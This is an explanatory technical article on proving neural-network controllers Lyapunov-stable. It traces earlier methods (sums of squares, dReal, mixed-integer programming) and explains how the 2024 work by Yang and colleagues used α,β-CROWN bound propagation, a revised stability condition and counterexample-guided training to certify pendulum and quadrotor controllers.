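# Lyapunov-stable neural control verified with α,β-CROWN

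## Proving neural controllers stable before 2024

A neural controller is a neural network that takes a machine's state, such as the angle and speed of a robot arm, and outputs a command, such as a motor torque. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained neural controllers for simulated pendulums, vehicles and quadrotor drones, and proved that each one returns its system to a target state from any starting state in a specified region. Their proofs used α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs of neural networks, whereas earlier groups had used slower general-purpose solvers. They also gave the first such proofs for neural controllers that receive only sensor readings.

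### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Take a pendulum on a motorised pivot, which the controller must hold upright. Its state x consists of two numbers, the angle from vertical and the angular velocity. A computer reads the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.05 seconds, and sets the torque u for the next interval. The physics over one interval then amounts to a function f:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

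A controller π sets the input u(t) = π(x(t)), so each state determines the next. The target x* is an equilibrium. For example, a pendulum exactly upright and at rest stays there under the right constant torque. The problem gets hard when the motor's maximum torque is too low to push a fallen pendulum straight back up, so the controller has to swing it up instead.

Simulating a controller from many starting states tests it only from those states, and only for as long as each simulation runs. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, ran 10,000 simulations of a planar quadrotor under one of their neural controllers, starting from states in a box slightly wider than the one they had verified. Four runs failed. If they had stopped at 1,000 runs, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

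Lyapunov's method, which dates from 1892, gets around simulation by way of an energy-like quantity. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces it with a pendulum that hangs down and has friction b. There is no usable formula for its motion over time, but its energy changes at the rate −b × (angular velocity)², which is never positive. The energy therefore drains away until the pendulum comes to rest. For the upright pendulum mechanical energy will not do, since standing up takes more energy than hanging down. The designer has to find some other function V, together with a controller that pushes V downhill. V is a Lyapunov function if it meets three conditions:

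- V(x*) = 0 at the target;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1−κ) V(x(t)) at every state in the region, where κ, the decay rate, lies between 0 and 1.

Applying the last condition t times gives V(x(t)) ≤ (1−κ)^t V(x(0)). With κ = 0.1, V is at most about half a percent of its starting value after fifty steps. Because V is zero only at x*, the state must approach x* as V approaches zero.

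This argument works only while the state stays where the conditions hold. A pendulum's state could drift out of the checked region even if V fell at every step. An invariant set prevents this, because the system never leaves it once inside. Level sets of V, the states with V(x) below some number ρ, are natural candidates because V cannot rise back above ρ. An invariant level set on which V keeps falling lies inside the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. The true region of attraction is usually too hard to find exactly, so the practical aim is to certify as much of it as possible.

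All this assumes state feedback, in which the controller receives the full state. Under output feedback, it receives only sensor readings. A pendulum with only an angle sensor needs an observer, a component that estimates velocity from successive readings. A proof then has to cover the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of dimensions, from two to four for the pendulum.

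### Linear and polynomial controllers

Control engineers had long been able to prove simpler controllers stable. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) uses a linear approximation of the physics near the target and computes the linear controller that minimises a quadratic cost. The cost function can also serve as a candidate for V. The guarantee holds for the real, nonlinear system only close to the target. Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake (2012) point out in *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* that the method also cannot account for torque limits.

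Sums-of-squares programming extends the proof to a wider region. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and convex optimisation can search for such a decomposition efficiently. In one of Tedrake's examples, which is small enough to do by hand, the system moves in continuous time at the rate −x + x³. The candidate Lyapunov function is V = x², which changes at the rate V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴. To prove that V̇ is negative wherever V ≤ ρ, it suffices to find a non-negative polynomial λ for which −V̇ + λ(V − ρ) is a sum of squares. Inside the level set, the term with λ is zero or negative, so −V̇ is at least as large as the sum of squares. With λ = 2x², the expression simplifies to 2(1−ρ)x², which is a square for every ρ below 1. Every start between −1 and 1 therefore converges to 0. This is the exact region of convergence, because the system is stationary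 at ±1.

In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) combined many local LQR controllers and used sums of squares to compute the region in which each one works. Majumdar and colleagues searched for polynomial controllers directly and tested them on a real double pendulum with a weak motor. *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presented a single polynomial-based controller that could swing up and balance a cart-pole, a pole hinged to a sliding cart. *Synthesizing Stable Reduced-Order Visuomotor Policies for Nonlinear Systems via Sums-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) certified polynomial controllers that act on observations, so the 2024 claim to be first with output feedback is specific to neural controllers.

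Sum-of-squares methods cannot handle a typical neural network, however, because it is not a polynomial. Even for polynomial systems, a failed search does not show that the system is unstable, because some stable systems of this kind have no polynomial Lyapunov function and some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

### An SMT solver in the training loop

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) used a neural network as V and checked it with dReal, an SMT solver. SMT solvers of this kind are general-purpose programs that decide whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution. The paper worked in continuous time, where the decrease condition is V̇ < 0.

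Their method uses counterexample-guided training, which most later work adopted. A learner adjusts the controller and V by gradient descent on a finite set of sampled states, with a loss that sums the violations of V > 0 and V̇ < 0. A falsifier, in this case the solver dReal, then searches the whole region for a state x outside a tiny ball around the target where V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0. If dReal finds such a state, the learner adds it to the training set and resumes training. If dReal proves that there is none, training ends and the proof is complete.

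dReal answers approximately, but its errors go in a harmless direction. "No solution" is exact. "Solution found" may refer to a slightly loosened version of the formula, so the state it returns may not be a real violation, and the only cost is one superfluous training sample. The tiny ball is there because V and V̇ both vanish at the target, where numerical error would swamp the comparison.

Chang and colleagues reported regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than LQR's on four systems with two to six states. Their Lyapunov function V was a neural network, but the controller, which they initialized with the LQR solution, was "almost always linear in practice".

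For a balancing two-link arm with four states, learning took about 235 times as long as for the pendulum, and the solver's checks took about 760 times as long. A six-state ducted fan, a model of a hovering aircraft, took less time than the arm, so the number of states only partly explains the difficulty. The difficulty for an SMT solver comes from the formula itself, which nests V, the controller and the physics inside one another. For both the arm and the fan, the group also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

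Others have had difficulty getting that far. Yang and colleagues refer to errors and reproducibility problems with the method beyond two dimensions, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the method's training did not converge in reasonable time for systems with four or more dimensions. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues added a network that learns the physics from data, but handled only two-dimensional systems. dReal is still used for systems of about this size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses it to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three states.

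### Mixed-integer programming on a learned model

Dai and colleagues made the controller a neural network too. They replaced the SMT solver with mixed-integer programming (MIP), which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Three of the researchers, Hongkai Dai, Lujie Yang and Russ Tedrake, later co-wrote the 2024 paper.

The match with neural networks comes from the leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces: it outputs max(y, cy) for an input y and a fixed c below 1. Four linear inequalities and one variable that is either 0 or 1 describe it exactly, with the variable recording which piece applies. A network of such units is piecewise linear, and feeding one piecewise-linear function into another gives a third. If V, π and f are all of this kind, the worst violation of the decrease condition over a box B,

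max over x in B of V(f(x, π(x))) − (1−κ) V(x),

is a problem that a MIP solver can solve to the global optimum. If the maximum is zero, the condition holds everywhere in B. Otherwise the solver returns the worst offender, usually with a list of lesser ones, and these go into the training set.

The pendulum's dynamics f include a sine, which is not piecewise linear, so the group first trained a small network to approximate f and then proved stability for the approximation. The mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the planar quadrotor. It was about a hundred times larger for a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 states, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When the group simulated this quadrotor with its real equations, V sometimes increased along the trajectory. The quadrotor still reached the target in their simulations, but the proof does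 not explain why.

The networks were tiny, and even the 12-state controller had only two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons. On deliberately small boxes, training on counterexamples from the solver took an average of 8.4 seconds for the pendulum and about 16 minutes for the six-state planar quadrotor, but reached a five-day limit on the 12-state system. An alternative method, which differentiates through the solver's answer to reduce the worst violation directly, finished the 12-state case in 65.7 hours. Dai and colleagues suspected that the counterexample method was overfitting, because a few collected states cannot represent a 12-dimensional space and fixing the known violations creates new ones elsewhere. Larger boxes took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. Dai and colleagues identified the solver as the bottleneck, since each neuron adds a binary variable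 and the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

### Bounding the true dynamics

Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, also used MIP, but without the learned model. They divided the box into cells and enclosed the true f between linear lower and upper bounds in each cell. The solver then looks for a violation by any next state between the bounds. If it finds none, the true f has no violation in that cell either. If it finds a violation that the true f does not produce, the bounds were too loose, so the program splits the cell and tries again.

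They also used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of the MIP solver for most of the counterexample search. PGD starts from random states and follows the gradient towards larger violations, clipping each step to stay in the box. It takes little compute and often finds violations, but it cannot prove that none exist. The solver therefore ran only after a round of training on the violations PGD found, either to confirm that none remained or to find ones PGD had missed. Without PGD, training for the pendulum took over 300 seconds instead of about 8, and only one run in ten succeeded for a path-following vehicle.

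To see how much the MIP solver itself mattered, they swapped dReal into the same procedure:

| System | States | With MIP | With dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 8.1 s | 6.0 s |
| Path tracking (LQR start) | 2 | 9.8 s | 421 s, 60% of runs succeed |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.9 hours | no proof within 2 hours |

dReal was slightly faster on the pendulum and then fell away quickly.

Wu and colleagues required V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at every step outside a small cube around the target. Because V is positive outside the cube, a trajectory starting at x(0) enters the cube within about V(x(0))/ζ steps. They then proved a guarantee slightly different from convergence, that the state eventually stays near the target, and as near as desired if the cube is small enough.

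They reported one more success, on a six-state planar aircraft model named PVTOL, after 13 hours of training on average. Yang and colleagues found that the code skipped states in which at least one coordinate is below 0.1 in size, when it should have skipped only states in which all coordinates are that small. This left out nearly half of the six-dimensional box. With the error fixed, training no longer finished, so the four-state cart-pole is the largest system for which this method has a sound proof.

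### From a box to a certified region

None of these solvers could work directly on a level set of V, whose shape changes whenever training changes V. They needed a region fixed in advance, so all three groups first proved the decrease condition over the entire box B, then looked for the largest level set that fits inside B. Dai and colleagues did this by solving another MIP problem to find the smallest value of V on the boundary of B, and setting ρ to that value.

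Wu and colleagues noticed a gap in the second step. A continuous-time system must cross the boundary to leave the box, but a discrete-time system can jump over it and land at a point outside where V is low and the system's later behavior is unknown. They bounded how far one step from the box can reach, and set ρ just below the minimum of V over the shell between the edge of the box and that distance. V decreases at each step from inside the level set, so the next state has V below ρ and cannot be in the shell, where V is always above ρ.

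The certified regions were small. For the cart-pole, Wu and colleagues certified an average volume of 0.021 inside a box of volume 16. Dai and colleagues saw pendulums converge from many starting states outside their certified region, and even from outside the box. They attributed the small region to fixing V first and fitting the level set afterwards. Yang and colleagues later attributed it to the method itself, which requires V to decrease even in corners of the box that the final region leaves out.

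## The 2024 stability condition and how α,β-CROWN checks it

Yang and colleagues also worked over a fixed box B, because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, but they changed what the verifier has to prove there. Write x⁺ for f(x, π(x)), the state one step after x. Their condition is that every state x in B satisfies at least one of these:

- V(x) ≥ ρ;
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ) V(x), and x⁺ lies in B.

The certified region S consists of the states in B with V(x) < ρ. States in B but outside S satisfy the condition automatically, regardless of how V behaves there.

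S is invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. Any x in S has V(x) < ρ, so it must satisfy the other alternative, which means that x⁺ lies in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ) V(x) < ρ. Therefore x⁺ is also in S, and the same argument applies to every later step. The state never leaves S, and V shrinks to zero, which brings the state to the target.

The verifier does not need to check that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, because Yang and colleagues build V that way. One of their two forms is

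V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ (εI + RᵀR) (x − x*),

where ε is a small positive number and training adjusts the matrix R. The matrix in the middle is positive definite whatever R is, so V is positive everywhere except at x*.

The new condition is also no stricter than necessary, because it holds over B exactly when, for every x in S, V falls at the required rate and the next state stays in B. It replaces a condition on S, whose shape depends on V, with an equivalent condition on the box B.

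### Why the certified region grows

The earlier method required the Lyapunov function to decrease over all of the box B, then certified the largest level set inside B. The first requirement was too strict. A controller may not be able to stabilise every state in B, so training could fail because of states where no guarantee was claimed. The certified region was also too small, because the level set could not grow any further once it touched one side of B.

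Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves in a plane according to x⁺ = x + 0.1u, with the controller u = −x. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9. With V = x·x, the squared distance from the origin, each step multiplies V by 0.81, which meets the requirement for κ = 0.1. Let B be the square [−1, 1]². Each step moves a point in the square towards the origin, so the point stays in the square and the new condition holds for every ρ. V equals 2 at the corners, so choosing ρ just above 2 certifies the whole square, which has area 4. Under the old method, ρ could be no more than 1, the smallest value of V on the boundary, which gives a disc of area π, or 79% of the square's area.

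The loss grows quickly with dimension. For the same system with six coordinates, the largest ball inside the box fills about 8% of it, and with eight coordinates it fills about 1.6%. A box that S nearly fills also reduces the verifier's work, because less of the box lies outside S.

S cannot extend to the boundary of B everywhere, though. A pendulum at the largest angle in B and still swinging outward will be outside B one step later, so V must be at least ρ at that state.

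Requiring x⁺ to lie in B also rules out the jumps over the boundary that Wu and colleagues had noticed. Suppose B is the interval [−1, 1] and V equals |x| inside it, but V dips to 0.1 at x = 3. A step from 0.5 to 3 lowers V from 0.5 to 0.1, so it satisfies the decrease condition, but it takes the state outside B, to a place that nobody has checked. Yang and colleagues criticise all three earlier groups for certifying regions that might not be invariant. This criticism is fair to Dai and colleagues, but not to Chang and colleagues, who worked in continuous time, or to Wu and colleagues, who had lowered ρ to prevent jumps. The 2024 condition prevents jumps without making the region smaller than necessary.

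### Bound propagation

α,β-CROWN comes from research on image classifiers, where the usual task is to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the classifier's answer. It took first place in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its basic task is to prove that a function is positive everywhere in a box. The function can be any composition of supported elementary operations, so the controller, the physics and V can all go into one formula. Yang and colleagues added support for the operations their systems needed, such as trigonometric functions.

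A one-dimensional example shows the method. Let

g(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x on [−1, 1],

where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. To prove that g is positive, the verifier replaces ReLU with a straight line that never rises above it. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 qualifies, which gives

g(x) ≥ 0.1 + (α − 0.5)x.

A linear function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint, so the bound is easy to compute. With α = 0 the bound is −0.4, at x = 1, which proves nothing. With α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, the exact minimum. The verifier improves such slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, and the α in its name refers to them.

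Splitting the interval at 0 also works. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x, so g(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0, so g(x) = 0.1 − 0.5x. In both cases g(x) is at least 0.1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including the constraints from splits on individual neurons when computing the bounds. For control problems, the program usually splits the box of states instead.

Plain interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each term, does much worse here. On [0, 1] it puts ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and −0.5x between −0.5 and 0. Adding the lowest values and the constant 0.1 gives a lower bound of −0.4 for g. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x. It could prove that g is positive on the piece next to 0 only if that piece were less than 0.2 wide. This matters a great deal in a Lyapunov condition, because V(x⁺) and V(x) both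 depend on x and the proof depends on the difference between them.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial co-written by Huan Zhang, who also worked on the 2024 paper, describes the procedure for larger networks. The program starts at the output and works backwards. At each nonlinear operation, it substitutes a lower line if the operation's result has a positive coefficient and an upper line if the coefficient is negative. When it reaches the input, it has a single linear function of the state that lies below the original function throughout the box. The minimum of this linear function is at the corner of the box given by the signs of its coefficients. The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

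The lines for each operation depend on the range of values that can enter it. For example, a ReLU whose input is always positive needs no approximation. The program can find these ranges by applying the same backward procedure to the earlier part of the formula.

Sine and multiplication need lines of their own. Between 0 and π the sine curve bends downwards, so the chord between the ends of an interval lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 the roles swap, and an interval that spans 0 takes suitable tangents on both sides. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, the inequality (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 rearranges to

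xy ≥ bx + ay − ab,

which is linear in x and y. The other corners of the box supply a second lower bound and two upper bounds. With these rules the verifier can work on a pendulum's actual equations, whereas Dai and colleagues had to prove stability for a learned approximation.

### Branch-and-bound on the stability condition

For a given box of states, α,β-CROWN computes lower bounds on V(x) − ρ and on (1−κ)V(x) − V(x⁺), and bounds on each coordinate of x⁺. If the bounds prove that V(x) − ρ is never negative, the whole box lies outside S and passes. The box also passes if the bounds prove that V falls fast enough throughout the box and x⁺ stays within B. Otherwise, the program splits the box in two and checks each half.

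Boxes that straddle the edge of S often need to be split several times. Part of such a box may lie outside S and violate the decrease condition, which is allowed, while the rest lies inside S and satisfies it. The whole box then meets neither alternative, but smaller pieces can pass separately. Splitting also tightens the bounds, because a straight line fits a curve more closely over a shorter interval.

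The number of boxes can become very large, since halving every side of a six-dimensional box makes 64 pieces. The program therefore bounds tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which suits the method because each box requires the same arithmetic. The simplest way to choose which side to cut is to take the longest. Li and colleagues usually multiply each side's length by the size of that coordinate's coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, where a cut is likely to help most.

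α,β-CROWN first runs projected gradient descent to search for a violation, since a single real one disproves the condition. If it finds none, it computes bounds once over the whole box, and it begins splitting only if those bounds are inconclusive. A run can end in a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout.

The decrease condition is hardest to verify at the target, where V(x) and V(x⁺) are both zero and the condition holds with equality. If the target lies in the interior of a box, a linear lower bound on (1−κ)V(x) − V(x⁺) has to be non-negative throughout the box but cannot exceed zero at the target. The only linear function with both properties is zero everywhere. If the target is at a corner, many linear functions qualify. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the target, which puts the target at the corners of the resulting boxes.

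This procedure checks one value of ρ, and a larger ρ gives a larger S. Lowering ρ can only make the condition easier to satisfy, so bisection can find the largest value that works. The search starts from an estimate made during training. If the verifier proves the condition for that value, the search raises ρ by a fixed factor until a proof fails. Otherwise, it lowers ρ until a proof succeeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest ρ proved and the smallest ρ that failed. In a pendulum example in Yang and colleagues' public code, the search starts at 603.5 and ends with a proof at 708.06 and a failure at 708.13. A failure may be only a timeout, so the true limit could be higher.

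### Timings on existing models

Yang and colleagues tested the verifier separately from their training method by applying it to controllers and Lyapunov functions trained with Wu and colleagues' code. They kept the same physics and parameters. Wu and colleagues' own verifier uses mixed-integer programming (MIP).

| System | States | α,β-CROWN | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
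| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| Planar aircraft (PVTOL) | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Starting the program took most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum. The advantage of α,β-CROWN appears as the problems get harder. It was about 3.5 times as fast on the cart-pole and nine times as fast on PVTOL. The test compared two whole procedures, so we can't tell from these ratios how much of the speedup came from bound propagation and how much from the GPU or the new condition. For the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle, Yang and colleagues also plotted the regions certified for the same trained models. Their regions were larger and ran along the edges of B, while the earlier ones touched the boundary at a single point.

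The model in the PVTOL row comes from the faulty version of Wu and colleagues' code, which skipped nearly half of the box. Yang and colleagues left out the same states in their own timing, so the comparison is fair, but neither time is for a complete stability proof. There was no valid model on which to repeat the test, because the corrected code could not train a PVTOL controller.

### What could make a "verified" answer wrong

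The theorem requires the condition at every state in B, but the public code leaves out a small zone around the target, by default 0.1% of the region. According to the instructions, the verifier may run into numerical trouble there because V is so close to zero. The pendulum's box runs from −12 to 12 in both coordinates. With 0.1% measured along each side, the excluded zone is a square that extends 0.012 from the target in each direction.

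A check with this gap proves that every trajectory starting in S reaches the small zone, since V falls by at least the fraction κ at every step until then. It does not prove what happens afterwards. Because the target is an equilibrium and the physics is continuous, a state close enough to the target will still be close one step later. Proving that 0.1% is close enough requires a separate argument, like the one Wu and colleagues gave for the cube they left out.

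Li and colleagues instead use a small tolerance in one of their code examples. With κ = 0.1, the program accepts any state at which V(x⁺) exceeds (1−κ)V(x) by less than 10⁻⁶. Over many steps, this excess adds up to at most 10⁻⁶/κ, or 10⁻⁵. Such a proof therefore shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ if the state stays in the checked region, but not that it reaches zero.

Other researchers have closed the gap with a separate proof near the origin. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) proves local stability with a quadratic Lyapunov function and the mean value theorem, which avoids the false counterexamples that dReal can return close to the origin. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how far the system departs from its leading terms near the origin, then uses dReal and α,β-CROWN for the rest of the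 region.

Rounding is a more general problem. Bound propagation assumes exact real numbers, but α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to Ladner and colleagues, and the 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits. A bound computed as slightly above zero might really be slightly below it. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* notes that rounding errors accumulate during computation and that rigorous treatment of them is not yet widespread among neural-network verifiers. Rounding also affects the controller when it runs on a real computer, making its outputs differ slightly from those of the function in the proof. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, observes that most work on certifying neural networks proves soundness only for exact arithmetic.

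κ gives the decrease condition some protection against rounding error. If the error is smaller than half of κV(x), V still falls by at least the fraction κ/2, and the convergence argument still holds. This margin shrinks to zero at the target, which is another reason to treat the region around it separately. The requirement that x⁺ stay in B has no built-in margin. Networks can be built so that rounding makes a verifier return a false "verified", but this does not show that an ordinary trained controller would cause the same error by accident.

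The competition organisers have also had to deal with such borderline cases. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could be credited with proving a property and another with refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the original specification exactly before it could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this check still depends on the rounding in the reference software.

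The remaining risk is programming errors, which have occurred. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 classification networks to contain 206 known counterexamples that gradient searches would miss. A verifier that declares any of these cases safe is wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The developers have since fixed the one in α,β-CROWN's bounding library. Three of the researchers, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi, also co-wrote the 2024 control paper. The benchmark contains no control problems, so it does not show whether the α,β-CROWN bug affected any stability proof.

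A second verifier offers some protection against such bugs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included the 2024 paper's two quadrotor models as a public benchmark, so developers of other tools could try the same kind of proof. The test cases are random pieces of B, with time limits of 100 seconds for state feedback and 200 for output feedback. Agreement between tools on these pieces makes a gross error less likely, but it is not a second proof for the whole certified region.

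## Training the controllers, and what was proved in 2024

α,β-CROWN checks a controller and a V that already exist. To produce them, Yang and colleagues trained both together by gradient descent, along with an observer when the controller receives only sensor readings. They built some of the required properties into the formulas, so that no setting of the networks' weights could break them.

### The controller, the observer and V

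Under state feedback, the controller is

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, u_lo, u_up).

Here φ is a neural network, u* is the input that holds the system at the target x*, and clamp restricts the result to the motor's limits. At x* the two network terms cancel, so the controller outputs u*. For a quadrotor, u* is the thrust that balances gravity. With any other output at x*, the target would not be an equilibrium and no V could satisfy the conditions. The clamp is part of the verified formula, so the proof accounts for the motor's limits.

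Under output feedback, the sensors supply a reading y = h(x), and the observer keeps an estimate x̂ of the state. At each step it computes

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0).

The first term predicts the next state from the physics. The other two correct the prediction using y − h(x̂), the difference between the actual reading and the reading expected from the estimate. A Luenberger observer, the standard design from control theory, multiplies this difference by a fixed matrix. Yang and colleagues replaced the matrix with the network φ_obs. If the estimate is exactly right, the difference is zero, the network terms cancel, and the next estimate is also exact.

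A single reading may not reveal an error. Suppose an observer has the right estimate of a pendulum's angle but the wrong estimate of its velocity. The angle sensor's reading matches the estimate, so the observer makes no correction. One step later, the predicted angle is off by roughly the velocity error times the step length, and the observer can begin to correct it.

The controller receives the reading as well as the estimate:

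π(x̂, y) = clamp(φ(x̂, y) − φ(x*, h(x*)) + u*, u_lo, u_up).

For linear systems, the best controller needs only the state estimate. Yang and colleagues also give the controller the sensor reading because their systems are nonlinear. The reading lets the controller react differently to two true states that share an estimate.

Because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong command, the proof covers both the true state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x. Yang and colleagues combine them into one state ξ = (x, e), whose target ξ* is the target state with zero error. This joint state has four dimensions for the pendulum and eight for the quadrotor. Under state feedback, ξ is x.

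V is a function of ξ. It can take the quadratic form given earlier, with ξ in place of x, or a neural form:

V(ξ) = |φ_V(ξ) − φ_V(ξ*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(ξ − ξ*)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Both terms are zero at the target. The first is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere else because the matrix is invertible. The level sets of a quadratic V are always ellipsoids, while a neural V can bend them to fit the system. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found quadratic functions often easier to train.

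### The training loop

The training is counterexample-guided, and each round has three steps:

1. Estimate ρ. The program samples points on the surface of the box B and uses PGD to slide them towards lower values of V. It sets ρ to the lowest value found, multiplied by a factor γ.
2. Search B for violations of the stability condition, again with PGD, and add the resulting states to the training set.
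3. Update the networks and R by gradient descent on the stored states.

With γ = 1, the level set could only touch the edge of the box, as in the earlier methods. Yang and colleagues set γ above 1 to push it past the edge. They also begin with a small box and enlarge it gradually. In the instructions for their public code, they recommend starting at a tenth of the final size and initializing the networks for each new box with those trained on the previous one.

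To measure a violation, let F(ξ) = V(ξ⁺) − (1−κ)V(ξ), which is positive when V falls too slowly, and let H(ξ⁺) be the distance by which the next state lies outside B, summed over coordinates. The violation at ξ is

min(ReLU(F(ξ)) + c₀H(ξ⁺), ρ − V(ξ)),

or zero if this is negative. The constant c₀ weights leaving the box against a slow decrease. The first entry is zero when V falls fast enough and the next state stays in B. The second is zero or negative when ξ lies outside the certified region S. Either is enough, so the formula takes the smaller.

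The minimum also determines how training repairs a violation, because the gradient comes only from the smaller entry. Suppose ρ = 1 and a state has F = 0.3 and H = 0. If V = 0.9 there, the second entry is smaller, at 0.1, and training raises V at that state, which pushes the state out of S. If V = 0.2, the first entry is smaller, and training pushes toward a faster decrease in V. Training thus removes difficult states near the edge of the region and improves the controller on those near the target.

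On its own, this loss could shrink S to almost nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that a V that is large almost everywhere satisfies the condition trivially. Yang and colleagues would like to maximise the volume of S, but there is no formula for it. They instead choose candidate states ξᵢ that S should contain, and add the loss

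L_roa = Σ ReLU(V(ξᵢ)/ρ − 1),

which penalises every candidate still outside.

Yang and colleagues take the candidates from a single level set of a reference function, initially LQR's Lyapunov function, because irregularly scattered candidates would pull the region in conflicting directions. Under output feedback, the reference function has a second term for the estimation error, which allows larger errors in coordinates that are harder to estimate. Once S is reasonably large, new candidates can come from just outside it.

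The full loss is

L = Σ violations + c₁L_roa + c₂‖θ‖₁ + c₃L_obs,

where θ stands for everything being trained and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the weights. The term ‖θ‖₁ favours small weights, which keep the networks' outputs from changing steeply. The verifier's linear bounds are then tighter, and it has to split fewer boxes. L_obs applies only to output feedback. It is the distance between the observer's next estimate and the true next state, summed over random states in B. Without it, training easily diverged and the observer became unstable.

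### Running the verifier only after training

Unlike Chang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, Yang and colleagues use only PGD during training and run α,β-CROWN once the networks are finished. Training this way takes much less computation, and it cannot make the final proof unsound because the verifier still has to cover the whole box. If PGD still finds violations at the end of training, they say to lower γ until it finds none, which shrinks the region.

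Counterexample-guided training can produce networks that have no violations but are still slow to verify. PGD tests individual states, whereas the verifier has to bound V over whole boxes of states, and only the loss's penalty on large weights encourages those bounds to be tight. Shi and colleagues blame this mismatch for the long verification times of the 2024 models. Li and colleagues add that this kind of training usually needs specially designed starting points.

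### Results

Yang and colleagues verified five trained systems. In this table, "8, 8" means two layers of eight neurons each, and the dimensions include the estimation error where there is one.

| System | Feedback | Dimensions | V | Controller | Observer | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | State | 2 | Neural: 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | – | 33 s |
| Path tracking | State | 2 | Neural: 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | – | 39 s |
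| Planar quadrotor | State | 6 | Quadratic | 8, 8 | – | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | Quadratic | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | Lidar | 8 | Quadratic | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

The two quadrotors took by far the longest even though they have the simplest V and the smallest controllers, so network size can't explain the difference. Much of the extra time probably comes from the verifier having to split the box along more dimensions.

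The output-feedback quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and has to hold a height of 1 m above the ground. Its lidar measures the distance to the ground along six rays, spread over 27 degrees to each side, with a maximum range of 5 m. The distance along a ray depends on the cosine of the tilt, so the sensor function is not a polynomial and sum-of-squares methods cannot handle it directly. The readings depend on height and tilt, and the observer has to estimate how fast both are changing.

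The box for this system is small. It allows the height to be up to 10 cm and the tilt up to 36 degrees from the target, with estimation errors of up to 5 cm and 18 degrees. The state-feedback quadrotor has a much larger box, which extends 0.75 m in each direction and includes tilts of up to 90 degrees and speeds of up to 4 m/s along each axis.

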